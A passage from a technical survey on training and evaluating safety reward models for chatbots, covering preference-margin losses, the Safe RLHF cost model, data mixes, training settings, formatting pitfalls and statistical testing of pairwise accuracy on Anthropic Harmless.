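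Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, ran a more careful test of what preference strength is worth. Annotators rated each of two responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, then said which response was better and by how much. The researchers could therefore compare ratings and choices on the same prompts and responses. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters on 6,766 pairs, and also tried a third way to use the strength m, as a multiplier:

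L = −m · log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Multiplying the loss by m has the same effect as showing the model a strongly preferred pair m times. It doesn't require any particular gap between the two scores. When a pair with m = 3 is correctly ordered by 4 points, its gradient weight is 0.05 with the multiplier and 0.27 with the margin. In the 70/30 example, the best gap is 0.85 for any value of m.

The table gives percentage scores on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 comparisons. Its safety category mostly tests whether a model scores refusing an unsafe request higher than complying with it.

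| Training method | Overall | Safety category |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the helpfulness rating | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Binary ranking loss | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Ranking loss with margin | 91.5 | 94.6 |
| Ranking loss with multiplier | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Rating model, then ranking loss with multiplier | 93.7 | 94.3 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that ratings and choices work about equally well if the loss for choices accounts for the strength of each preference. The two kinds of label also complement each other. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, and training on ratings first and choices second gave the best result in the table.

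The margin raised the safety category score by four points but lowered the reasoning category score by three, so the overall score didn't change. The safety gain is not strong evidence of a benefit, because the training data excluded unsafe content and the models could have learned to prefer refusals only indirectly.

Strength ratings are also noisy. Annotators agreed only moderately on the direction and strength of their preferences (a weighted kappa of 0.49). Kappa reached 0.88 after the researchers collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three most similar, and discarded pairs on which people still disagreed or the average was close to a tie. A single annotator's "much better" is therefore weak evidence for a margin of 3.

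The public Anthropic Harmless data contain no strength ratings, so anyone who wants margins for those pairs has to generate them. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LEGEND*, did so with a language model's internal representations. They took a model that follows instructions but has no safety training, and collected its harmful answers to a set of harmful questions. They paired each answer with a stock refusal. The average difference between the representations of the refusals and the harmful answers gave them a "safety direction" v, scaled to length 1. The raw margin for a preference pair is how far apart its two responses lie along that direction:

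μ = (h_c − h_r) · v

They then sorted the pairs by μ and divided them into equal groups. With three groups, the margins are 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

On subsets of Anthropic Harmless and a second safety dataset, the margins raised reward model accuracy by about 2%. They also raised the win rate of responses chosen by best-of-N selection by about 10%. The method took one-eleventh as long as an earlier one that trains extra reward models to estimate the margins. But the safety direction separates refusals from compliance, and in many Anthropic pairs neither response is a proper refusal. For those pairs, a large μ might only mean that one of two bad replies sounds more like a refusal. The grouping also gives every pair a positive margin, including those in which the *rejected* response lies further in the safe direction.

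*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes setting the margin from the reward model's own confidence and reports better accuracy. This method needs no extra labels, but it risks amplifying the model's mistakes.

An initial reward model can also help select the pairs used to train a new one. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) address the fact that a binary label doesn't distinguish a 55/45 preference from a 95/5 one. They trained a reward model on both parts of HH-RLHF, sorted the pairs by the absolute difference between the two responses' scores, and trained a new model on the pairs with the largest differences.

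To test whether the differences were meaningful, GPT-4 judged 512 pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the original labels 83% of the time on the 20% of pairs with the largest differences, but less than half the time, which is worse than chance, on the 20% with the smallest. This suggests that many labels on close pairs carry little information about quality.

Filtering hardly changed the new reward models' accuracy on test pairs, but it improved the chatbots trained against them. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each chatbot's responses with the chosen responses in the test data. On the harmless prompts, the win rate of a chatbot based on Llama 2 rose from 86% with all the data to 93% with 60% of it. The win rate of a chatbot based on Mistral 7B rose from 68% to 84% with half the data. These are the best results among several cutoffs, which favors the method, but random subsets did worse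 even when their best results were picked the same way. Keeping less than about half the data usually hurt, perhaps because the models learned too simple a preference from the remaining pairs.

The paper also reports higher "calibrated accuracy", which is the probability implied by the model's score differences, averaged over the test pairs. A higher value doesn't necessarily mean better ranking. If it rises while actual accuracy stays the same, the score differences have widened but the ranking has not improved. The filter uses only the absolute score difference, so it keeps pairs that the first model confidently ranks the wrong way round, which include some of the most harmful labelling errors.

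### Meta's auxiliary safety loss

Even with a margin, the ranking loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a developer can't tell from a score alone whether a response is safe. To set a safety boundary, Meta had its annotators' safe/unsafe labels for the responses in each safety pair. Touvron and colleagues excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they thought people should prefer the safer response.

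They used these labels in an auxiliary safety loss, an added term that trains the model to separate safe from unsafe responses. They don't give its formula or say how they weighted it against the ranking loss. My guess is that it was a classification term like the ones in the cost model below, which would fit their description. They do report its effect on Meta's safety test pairs.

| Measure (%) | Without auxiliary loss | With auxiliary loss |
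|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all pairs | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| Accuracy, safe response chosen over unsafe | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy, both responses safe | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| Accuracy, both responses unsafe | 59.5 | 59.9 |
| Unsafe responses scoring below 0.5 | 73.0 | 90.4 |

Here the logistic function converts the scores to values between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a raw score of zero. Adding the auxiliary loss barely improved the ranking, but it reduced the share of unsafe responses that scored above the threshold, and so were missed, from 27% to less than 10%.

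However, the comparison doesn't include the rate of false alarms (safe responses flagged as unsafe). Subtracting a constant from every score would also raise recall, by pushing more responses of both kinds below the threshold. The small improvement in ranking suggests that the model did learn something about safety, but it doesn't show how much of the 17-point gain in recall came from better discrimination and how much from a shift in all the scores. Either would be useful to Meta, whose reinforcement learning applied a fixed threshold (0.15) to this score.

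### The Safe RLHF cost model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives a complete formula for combining rankings with safety labels. Crowdworkers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.

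The cost model's scores run in the opposite direction to a safety reward model's, with higher numbers for *more harmful* responses. If y_m is the more harmful response in a pair and y_l the less harmful one, the loss is

L = −log σ(C(x, y_m) − C(x, y_l)) − log σ(s_m · C(x, y_m)) − log σ(s_l · C(x, y_l))

where C is the cost and s is the safety label, +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the binary ranking loss with harm in place of preference. The other two push the cost of harmful responses above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it.

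Suppose someone asks how to steal a colleague's lunch, and the cost model scores a harmful reply at 1.2 and a harmless one at 0.4. The order is right, and the ranking term is 0.371. But the harmless reply should score below zero, so its safety term adds 0.913. The harmful reply's term adds 0.263, for a total loss of 1.547. Subtracting 0.8 from both scores gives 0.4 and −0.4, which leaves the ranking term unchanged but reduces the total to 1.397. The safety labels therefore set the zero point, which the ranking loss alone does not determine.

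Dai and colleagues show that the classification terms still fit the Bradley-Terry model. Imagine that each prompt has a response y₀ exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. The probability that a response y is more harmful than y₀ is

σ(C(x, y) − C(x, y₀)) = σ(C(x, y))

Labelling y harmful then amounts to picking it as worse than y₀. Labelling it harmless amounts to picking y₀ as the worse one, which has probability σ(−C(x, y)). So the loss for one pair combines three comparisons, one between the two real responses and one between each of them and the imaginary borderline response y₀, which nobody has to write.

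The borderline response also makes costs comparable across prompts, at least around zero. For any prompt, a cost of zero means that annotators would be evenly split over whether the response is harmful. Higher costs still reflect wider agreement that a response is harmful, not more severe harm.

Using one number for both a ranking and a safety judgement can create a conflict. If 99% of annotators would call each of two responses harmful, both costs should be about 4.6. But if 90% of annotators think the first response is worse than the second, its cost should be 2.2 higher. No pair of costs satisfies both conditions, so the trained costs will be a compromise. This conflict will arise most often when both responses are clearly harmful, as in many of the Anthropic pairs.

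Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of three rounds of chatbot training. The models ranked between 74% and 76% of test pairs correctly. They correctly classified 95.6% of responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two. By then, the researchers had started adding prompts from their own attacks on the chatbot, which probably made the test harder.

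The zero point let Dai and colleagues use reinforcement learning to maximise helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit, instead of adding helpfulness and safety scores with fixed weights. The penalty for harm rises when the average cost exceeds the limit and falls when it is well below. Without the classification terms, the limit would have no meaning and the method would reduce to fixed weights. The researchers tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, and none gave as good a combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. They also replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier, which improved harmlessness much less. These results support using rankings as well as labels, but they aren't conclusive because GPT-4 judged the comparisons and all of them used one chatbot with 7 billion parameters.

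### Training on single responses

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes a safety reward model trained without pairs. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses that a model had written, and annotators labelled each response "safe" or "unsafe" according to written guidelines. The safety model then learned to tell the two kinds apart one response at a time. DeepSeek gives no formula, but the usual loss for this task is

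L = −log σ(s · r(x, y))

with s = +1 for a safe response and −1 for an unsafe one. Apart from the reversed sign, this is the cost model's classification term without the ranking term.

DeepSeek did use pairs for helpfulness. It used an earlier DeepSeek model to compare two responses to each prompt four times, in random order, and kept only the 66,000 pairs with an average score difference above 1. Like other developers, DeepSeek used preference strength to select data but left it out of the loss. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, while the safety model also scores the reasoning, which can contain harmful content.

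Labels on single responses are simpler to collect, and each one directly shows whether a response breaks the rules. But they don't rank responses that have the same label, and in 82% of Meta's safety pairs, both responses do. A model trained on these labels gets no direct training signal to score a thoughtful refusal above a curt one, or a mild insult above a death threat.

This could matter in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, which generates 16 responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If all 16 are clearly safe, their scores may differ only slightly, and the division turns these slight differences into full-sized rewards and penalties, even though the model wouldn't have learned from the safety labels which of those responses is better. DeepSeek doesn't report the safety model's accuracy where it describes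 the model, or compare it with one trained on pairs, so the model's use in a successful system is weak evidence for choosing labels over rankings.

Other developers have continued to train safety reward models on pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter safety reward model based on Llama 3. Experts annotated its training pairs for safety violations in responses to adversarial prompts.

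### Ranking the rules as well as the responses

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) combines classification with an unusual kind of ranking. Its model takes a set of safety rules and the conversation as input, and returns a label and a score between 0 and 1. A developer can change the rules without retraining the model.

The classification loss trains the model to give the right label under the rules it reads. The ranking loss mostly compares *the same response under two versions of a rule*. If one version bans more than the other, the response should look less safe under the strict version:

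L = −log σ(ℓ(lenient) − ℓ(strict) − m)

Here ℓ is the log odds of the label "safe" and m is a margin. The paper swaps the strict and lenient terms, which would train the model to do the opposite of the intended task. This looks like a misprint, because the trained model does the intended task well.

To create the rules, a language model split each category of harm into types, ordered them by severity, and wrote guidelines that banned the worst few and allowed the rest. The wording didn't always have the intended effect, so Jiang and colleagues tested each pair of guidelines on real conversations. They kept a pair only if they could be confident that the strict version would flag at least 95% of what the lenient one did. They checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand, and 85 had the intended order. They also trained their model on 83,000 ordinary pairs of responses from the Safe RLHF project.

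The table compares the 8-billion-parameter model with the best of the other models that Jiang and colleagues tested. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Test | Configurable model | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, F1 | 0.911 | 0.931 |
| WildGuardMix, F1 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| CoSApien (unfamiliar rules), F1 | 0.946 | 0.869 |
| DynaBench (unfamiliar rules), F1 | 0.758 | 0.734 |
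| Safe RLHF response pairs, accuracy | 76.3% | 64.2% |
| BeaverTails strict and lenient rules, accuracy | 78.2% | 65.1% |
| WildGuardMix strict and lenient rules, accuracy | 64.8% | 59.8% |

The model's advantage in classification is on unfamiliar rules. Its lead in ranking is less surprising, because Jiang and colleagues trained it to rank and compared it with classifiers and a general chatbot. A fairer comparison is with a version of their own model that used neither the rewritten rules nor the strict and lenient pairs. That version ranked 66.1% of the Safe RLHF pairs correctly, and adding the strict and lenient pairs alone raised this to 76.6%. Learning to compare rules therefore seems to help the model compare responses too. The tests don't include Anthropic Harmless.

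The model doesn't follow its rules completely. Of the conversations that broke a single rule, it flagged 84% as unsafe. Explicitly permitting the content lowered this by 71 percentage points, but deleting the rule lowered it by only about 12. Evidently, the model still applies some of what it learned about harm in training when no rule covers the content. Some developers would welcome that as a precaution, but deleting a rule doesn't reliably allow the content it prohibited.

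Jiang and colleagues also used the model to train a chatbot for five settings, such as film production and language learning. The model gave the best combined score for safety and helpfulness in every setting, with each of two training methods. When they trained with reinforcement learning, however, the chatbot was less safe in all five settings than one trained with an ordinary Llama chatbot as the safety judge. Its combined scores were higher because it was more helpful.

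### When the extra labels are worth collecting

Plain preference pairs are enough for a developer who only wants to pick the best of several responses to one prompt. Strength ratings are most likely to help when the dataset is small. They helped Wang and colleagues with fewer than 7,000 pairs, while Meta found that the benefit of its margin shrank as its data grew. Reliable ratings need several annotators per pair, and the same budget could pay for several times as many single-annotator comparisons. If a developer has good ratings, the multiplier is a safer default than the margin because it doesn't force a gap between the scores.

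Safe/unsafe labels are worth collecting whenever someone will compare the score with a fixed threshold, as in a filter or a limit on average harm. A few hundred labels can help choose one threshold for a trained model, but they can't correct scores that are too high on some prompts and too low on others. To correct those scores, the model must be trained on labels from the whole range of prompts, and annotators need written guidelines clear enough to apply consistently.

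Labels without pairs suit a narrower job, such as blocking responses that break well-defined rules. The model also needs rankings if it has to steer a chatbot towards better refusals or the less harmful of two bad answers. Configurable rules require the additional work of generating and testing guidelines, so they make sense mainly for a developer that serves customers with different policies or expects its own policies to change often.

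## Choosing the data mix and training settings

After choosing the loss, a developer has to pick a language model to start from, decide whether one reward model should cover both safety and helpfulness, and assemble the training pairs. Few developers publish all of these choices. Meta's account of Llama 2 is the most detailed for a safety reward model, and Zhang and colleagues list exactly which pairs they trained their reward model on.

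### The starting model

Touvron and colleagues started both of Meta's reward models from checkpoints (saved copies) of the chatbot they were training, so that the reward models would have the same information as the chatbot. If a chatbot has learned the safe dose of a drug and its reward model hasn't, the reward model can't distinguish the right answer from a fluent but made-up one, and may score the made-up one higher.

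Zhang and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B, which Meta had trained only to continue text, although a chat version was available. This choice can matter a lot. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from different versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the same preference pairs. On RewardBench's safety category, the reward model built on the plain version scored 64.7%, and the one built on Meta's chat version scored 84.6%. A reward model built on a version that another group had fine-tuned only on example conversations scored 84.9%.

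The preference pairs in this experiment came from HelpSteer2, which excludes unsafe content, so the models' ability to recognise a good refusal must have come largely from their starting point. A developer with 100,000 safety pairs can teach a plain model much of this ability. Zhang and colleagues' model scored within a few points of Meta's on Anthropic Harmless.

The model family matters too. Ahrabian and colleagues compared 40 chat models and found that replacing Llama 3 with the best model of similar size raised the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. But the highest-scoring reward model isn't always the best one for training a chatbot. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning could give much worse results when the reward model and the chatbot came from different lineages. This finding supports Meta's choice but matters less for Zhang and colleagues,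 who mostly used their model to score other developers' chatbots.

The starting model also gives a reward model biases that preference data don't remove. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tested reward models by having them score every token in their vocabulary as a reply to a prompt. Models built on Llama and on Google's Gemma differed systematically in the values expressed by their highest-scoring words, and the same differences appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying language models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained new reward models on the same source and quantity of data. Two teams that use identical safety pairs but different starting models could therefore get reward models that score borderline replies differently.

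A reward model's size seems to matter less for safety than for other qualities. Touvron and colleagues found that larger reward models were generally more accurate for the same amount of data. On RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the one good response out of four, Malik and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model beat their 8-billion-parameter one by 7 points on factual accuracy and 8 on mathematics. On safety, the smaller model scored 89.6% and the larger one 88.4%, a difference well within the noise for 450 prompts. Meta's paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* also uses a smaller reward model for safety, with 8 billion parameters, than for helpfulness, with 70 billion, both starting from chat versions of Llama 3.

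### One model or two

Because safety and helpfulness sometimes conflict, Touvron and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each. A single model would have to pick the better response and also detect whether the prompt was an attack, since the same refusal can be right for one prompt and wrong for another.

Touvron and colleagues give two examples, with scores between 0 and 1. In the first, someone asks how a Ponzi scheme operates and how the masterminds set it up, and the chatbot lists the steps and adds that such schemes are illegal. This answer scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. In the second, someone wants to rip off customers by selling them cars that don't run. The chatbot's refusal scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. Averaging the two scores would give about 0.6 for both responses and hide their opposite strengths. They chose these examples to illustrate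 the conflict between safety and helpfulness, so the examples don't show how common it is.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on whether the separation improves the final chatbot. Annotators compared the same responses using both a single overall preference and separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers then trained three small chatbots with each kind of label and measured how often the result beat the original chatbot. Separate labels raised the win rate for helpfulness by 3 to 6 points. For harmlessness, they raised it by more than 5 points on two chatbots and by less than half a point on the third. Part of the gain may come from the training method, because the chatbots with separate labels used Safe RLHF, which limits average harm, while the others used ordinary RLHF.

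Running two reward models takes more computing power than running one, but the developer can change the balance between them without collecting new labels. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then added a third reward model that predicted whether a user would react to a reply with a heart emoji. Users seldom send hearts after a refusal, so this model gave low scores to some correct refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the safety model to compensate. This worked only partly, since safety still declined when the emoji model had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3.

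### Two recipes for the safety pairs

Meta trained its safety reward model on all of its own safety pairs and all of Anthropic Harmless, which together made up 90% of the mix. The other 10% were helpfulness pairs from Meta and public datasets. Touvron and colleagues chose this mix after trying several, and found that the helpfulness data especially improved accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe. Such pairs make up almost half of Meta's safety data. Annotators probably choose the more useful or better written response in these pairs, and helpfulness data train a model to recognise such responses.

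Meta first used public data while it waited for its own annotators' comparisons. Touvron and colleagues kept the public data in the mix because they saw no sign that it hurt the reward model. They hoped that more varied pairs would make it harder for the chatbot to exploit weaknesses in the score.

Zhang and colleagues combined 113,593 pairs from three sources.

| Source | Pairs | Share | Conversations | Who judged safety |
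|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, early release | 51,166 | 45% | Single-turn | Crowdworkers |
| Anthropic Harmless | 42,393 | 37% | Multi-turn | Crowdworkers |
| Replies from open chatbots | 20,034 | 18% | Single-turn | GPT-3.5 |

The early release of PKU-SafeRLHF had over 300,000 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues used only those with one safe and one unsafe response. In preliminary experiments, adding the other pairs made the reward model worse on their own test set. They read through the added pairs, found that the two responses often differed little in safety, and concluded that the labels were adding noise.

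For the third source, six open chatbots answered 24,250 questions designed to provoke unsafe replies, and GPT-3.5 rated each answer for safety from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues paired answers to the same question whose ratings differed by at least 3. They added these pairs because they planned to score replies from the same chatbots, and reward models do better on text similar to their training data.

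This recipe is almost the opposite of Meta's, which kept pairs of every kind and added helpfulness data. The difference may come from what each team measured. Meta's safety test set included pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses, so a model that had never trained on such pairs would have done badly. Zhang and colleagues wanted to detect when a chatbot's replies turned unsafe, and pairs with a clear contrast suit that purpose. They don't report how large the effect was or what their test set contained, so their result is weak evidence for filtering in general.

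Filtering also has a drawback. In this mix, only the Anthropic pairs include close comparisons between two bad replies, and no source was collected to teach the difference between a helpful safe answer and a useless one. A model trained on this mix could learn to give almost any refusal a high score.

Meta's 2025 safety model was trained on an even narrower data mix. Its pairs cover only adversarial prompts, and the paper mentions no helpfulness data. During reinforcement learning, the safety model scored only replies to adversarial prompts, while the helpfulness model scored replies to ordinary requests. The researchers found it important to match each reward model with prompts like those in its training data. A safety model used this way has less need to recognise a good answer to a harmless question.

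### What PKU-SafeRLHF contains

PKU-SafeRLHF is the main public alternative to Anthropic Harmless. Ji and colleagues describe its later release, which has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs and 166,800 preference pairs. Language models wrote 78% of the prompts and were told to make the requests range from mildly to severely harmful. The responses came from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions but given no separate safety training. To avoid pairs of near-identical responses, the researchers generated ten candidates for the second response and picked from the three least similar to the first.

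As in the Safe RLHF project, annotators gave each response a safety label and ranked each pair separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. This release has 19 categories of harm instead of 14, and annotators also rated the harm as minor, moderate or severe. They judged each response together with its question, so a refusal of a dangerous request counts as safe.

The helpfulness and harmlessness rankings have to be kept separate because they can favor different responses. In one record, a user asks for the most effective way to hack into a government database. Both responses comply, and both are labeled "unsafe" and "severe". Annotators ranked the first response as more helpful but also more harmful, so a developer who loaded the helpfulness ranking by mistake would train a safety model to prefer the more harmful response.

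GPT-4 suggested labels for the crowdworkers to accept or correct. The crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 82.3% of the time and with the researchers 83.8% of the time, well above the 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's annotators reported by Ouyang and colleagues. But people who have just read a suggested label are likely to agree with it, so some of the apparent consistency may reflect GPT-4's judgement, including its mistakes.

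### Training settings

The three most important settings are the number of epochs (passes through the data), the learning rate (which controls how much each update changes the parameters), and the batch size (the number of pairs used in each update). Zhang and colleagues don't give any of these for their reward model, so the table compares Meta's settings with those of other reward models. Two of these are general-purpose models from *Command A* (2025), which describes a chatbot for businesses from the Canadian company Cohere, and *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which examines why RLHF makes chatbots' answers longer.

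| Reward model | Epochs | Peak learning rate | Pairs per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touvron and colleagues | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ (70B), 1 × 10⁻⁵ (smaller) | 512 |
| Ji and colleagues | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Not given |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 |
| *Command A*, first stage | 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,024 |
| *A Long Way to Go* | Usually 1–2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2, accumulated over 2 steps |

Meta raised the learning rate to its peak over the first 3% of updates, with a minimum of five updates, and then gradually lowered it to a tenth of the peak. Each pair takes up two rows of a batch, one with the prompt and the chosen response and one with the prompt and the rejected response.

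These settings suit a very large dataset. At 512 pairs per batch, one epoch of Anthropic Harmless is only 83 updates, five of which would be spent warming up the learning rate. With 64 pairs per batch, as Ahrabian and colleagues used, an epoch has about 665 updates. A developer training on Anthropic Harmless alone should try smaller batches before concluding that one epoch is too short.

### Overfitting

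Touvron and colleagues stopped after one epoch because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments. *Command A* reports that performance collapsed on a second epoch because the reward model had memorised the data. Cohere's researchers instead trained in two stages and saved about 350,000 of their best examples for the second stage.

They also replaced the usual all-or-nothing label with a target probability t. The loss is then lowest at a finite score difference, log(t / (1 − t)), as in the earlier example of annotators who split 70/30. The most trusted pairs in the second stage had a target of 0.999, so their loss is lowest at a score difference of 6.9 points. Trusted ties had a target of 0.5, so their loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

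Other researchers have had less trouble with repeated data. In *A Long Way to Go*, accuracy on held-out pairs hadn't fallen much even after five epochs. Malik and colleagues found that training for more than one epoch could improve a reward model, contrary to the usual advice. Cohere's learning rate was four times as high as the one in *A Long Way to Go*, which may explain some of the disagreement, but these projects also differed in their data and models.

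Saving checkpoints during training and keeping the best one is safer than relying on a fixed number of epochs. Ahrabian and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 20 updates and chose among them by accuracy on validation pairs. With Anthropic Harmless, the validation pairs should come from conversations that are not in the training set, because pairs from one conversation share much of their text. They should also be separate from the test split, or the final accuracy will be too high.

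Early signs of overfitting may not show up in accuracy. Suppose a model ranks a held-out pair wrongly by 0.5 points, and after another epoch by 4 points. Its accuracy on that pair hasn't changed, but its loss has risen from 0.97 to 4.02. If the loss on held-out pairs rises while accuracy stays flat, the model is becoming more confident without getting better at ranking.

### Formatting errors

Formatting mistakes are easy to miss because the reward model still returns a score. Anthropic Harmless labels the turns "Human" and "Assistant", while each family of chat models has its own template, with special markers for the start and end of a turn. A developer who starts from a chat model should convert the dialogues to that model's template, or the reward model will have to relearn where each turn begins. Training with one template and scoring with another is a more serious mistake, because the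 accuracy measured during training would look normal but the scores in use could be unreliable. Scoring a few hundred labeled pairs through the finished system would reveal the problem.

Cutting long dialogues to a maximum length can also harm training. If the software cuts text from the end, it may remove the final reply from both dialogues in an Anthropic record and leave two identical inputs. The score difference is then zero, the loss is 0.693, and the model learns nothing from the pair. A cluster of pairs stuck at 0.693 is a good sign of this error. Removing the oldest turns instead, or dropping pairs that are too long, avoids it. Ji and colleagues set a limit of 1,024 tokens. The average Anthropic Harmless example is well under that limit, at about 150 tokens, but the average example in Meta's last batch of data had 1,008.

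The software also has to take the score from the right token. Dialogues in a batch vary in length, so the software fills out the shorter ones with padding tokens. If the padding comes at the end and the software takes the score from the last position, the score for a shorter dialogue comes from a padding token. Cohere's researchers put the padding at the start so that the final tokens of each pair lined up.

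### Data that go out of date

Even a correctly trained reward model gets worse as the chatbot changes, because the new replies look less like those in the reward model's training data. Touvron and colleagues warn that accuracy can drop quickly, so they collected fresh comparisons of replies from the latest version before each new round of chatbot training.

Between the first and last of the 14 weekly batches, the average reply grew from 159 to 259 tokens. The batches also grew, from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, so the newest kind of reply dominated the training data without any special weighting.

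A developer who relies on public datasets can't refresh them this way, and the replies in Anthropic Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF came from much weaker models than current chatbots. Zhang and colleagues added newly labelled replies from the chatbots they wanted to score, which is cheaper than Meta's approach but has to be repeated whenever those chatbots change. Testing the reward model on a small set of new human-labelled comparisons after each major chatbot update would show when it needs retraining.

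## Measuring accuracy on held-out harmlessness comparisons

The standard test of a safety reward model uses preference pairs that the model didn't see in training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, and random guessing gives 50%. The public test split of Anthropic Harmless has 2,312 pairs. Interpreting the accuracy requires some idea of how many labels are wrong and how many pairs contain two responses that are close in harmlessness.

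### Running the test

1. Load the test split of the harmless part only. By Chehbouni and colleagues' count, about 73% of HH-RLHF consists of helpfulness data, so accuracy on the full test data says little about safety.
2. Format the chosen and rejected dialogues exactly as in training, with the same turn markers and the same rule for shortening long dialogues.
3. Score each dialogue separately.
4. Subtract the rejected score from the chosen score, and count the pairs in which the difference is positive.
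5. Add half the number of ties, and divide by the number of pairs.

The rule for ties can change the measured accuracy. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) count a pair as correct only if the chosen response scores strictly higher, so ties count as failures. Under this rule, a broken model that gave every response the same score would get 0%. It would get 100% if ties counted as successes, and 50%, the same as guessing, if they received half credit.

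Ties are more common when the software stores scores at low precision. The sample code on Hugging Face for the GPT-2 reward model uses a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart, so two replies with nearly equal scores can tie. Computing the last layer in 32-bit precision avoids most of these ties.

Developers should publish the number of correct pairs and the total, as well as the percentage. The GPT-2 model's card gives an accuracy of 0.73698, which no whole number of correct pairs out of 2,312 can produce. It fits 1,698 out of 2,304, and 2,304 is exactly 36 batches of 64, so the evaluation script may have dropped an incomplete last batch. Leaving out eight pairs hardly affects the accuracy, but a percentage alone wouldn't reveal a larger omission.

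Testing a general chatbot as a judge differs slightly from testing a reward model. Touvron and colleagues showed GPT-4 both responses and asked it to choose the better one, whereas their reward models scored each response separately. Anyone who tests a chatbot this way should run every pair in both orders, because chatbots can favour an answer based on its position.

### Checks that catch mistakes

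The first check is for overlap between the test and training data. If a split assigns individual pairs to the test set at random, most test pairs will come from conversations that also appear in the training set, and the accuracy will be too high. Searching the training data for the opening turns of each test conversation reveals this overlap. If the starting model is a recent chat model, it may also have been trained on all of HH-RLHF, including the test split, because the dataset has been public since 2022.

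Cut-off replies are easy to find by looking for pairs with two identical inputs and converting a few inputs back to text.

An accuracy far below 50% usually means that the code has swapped the chosen and rejected columns, or that the model learned from helpfulness data alone.

Simple baselines show how much accuracy a model could get without understanding harm. One baseline always picks the shorter reply. Another picks the reply with a stock refusal phrase, such as "I can't help with that", and scores half a point when both replies or neither contain one. If either baseline gets 60% accuracy, a reward model at 62% has learned little beyond it.

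Oprea and Bâra provide some evidence that simple properties matter. They trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, then added four inputs: the response's length, a refusal indicator, a toxicity score and the similarity between prompt and response. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Every model scored below 0.74 with text alone, and the best reached 0.84 with the extra inputs. A language model could in principle work out all four properties from the text, so the size of the gain is surprising and worth replicating. Each property had only a weak effect by itself, so a poor result for the shorter-reply baseline doesn't prove that length is irrelevant. The reward model's accuracy is also worth reporting separately for pairs in which the chosen reply is shorter and pairs in which it is longer.

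### How precise the result is

An accuracy a, measured on n independent pairs, has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). For an accuracy of 72.5% on the whole test split, this is

√(0.725 × 0.275 / 2,312) = 0.0093

or about 0.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, from 70.7% to 74.3%. Breaking the results down further requires more data. When Bai and colleagues wanted to know whether their models' predicted probabilities were accurate, they held back 35% of the data instead of 5%.

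The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If the test split keeps conversations together, its 2,312 pairs come from about 580 conversations, and a model that gets one pair wrong may be more likely to get others from the same conversation wrong. With four pairs per conversation and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the variance would be 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 times as large, and the standard error would be about 1.1 points. A safer method is the bootstrap, in which the developer repeatedly resamples whole conversations with replacement and measures how much the accuracy varies between samples.

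The standard error accounts only for variation from the choice of test pairs. Retraining the model with the data in a different order would give a somewhat different accuracy, and measuring that variation requires repeated training runs.

### Comparing two models

Suppose model A ranks 1,711 of the 2,312 pairs correctly (74.0%) and model B ranks 1,676 correctly (72.5%). If we treat the two results as independent, the difference of 1.5 points has a standard error of 1.3 points and is not significant (p = 0.25).

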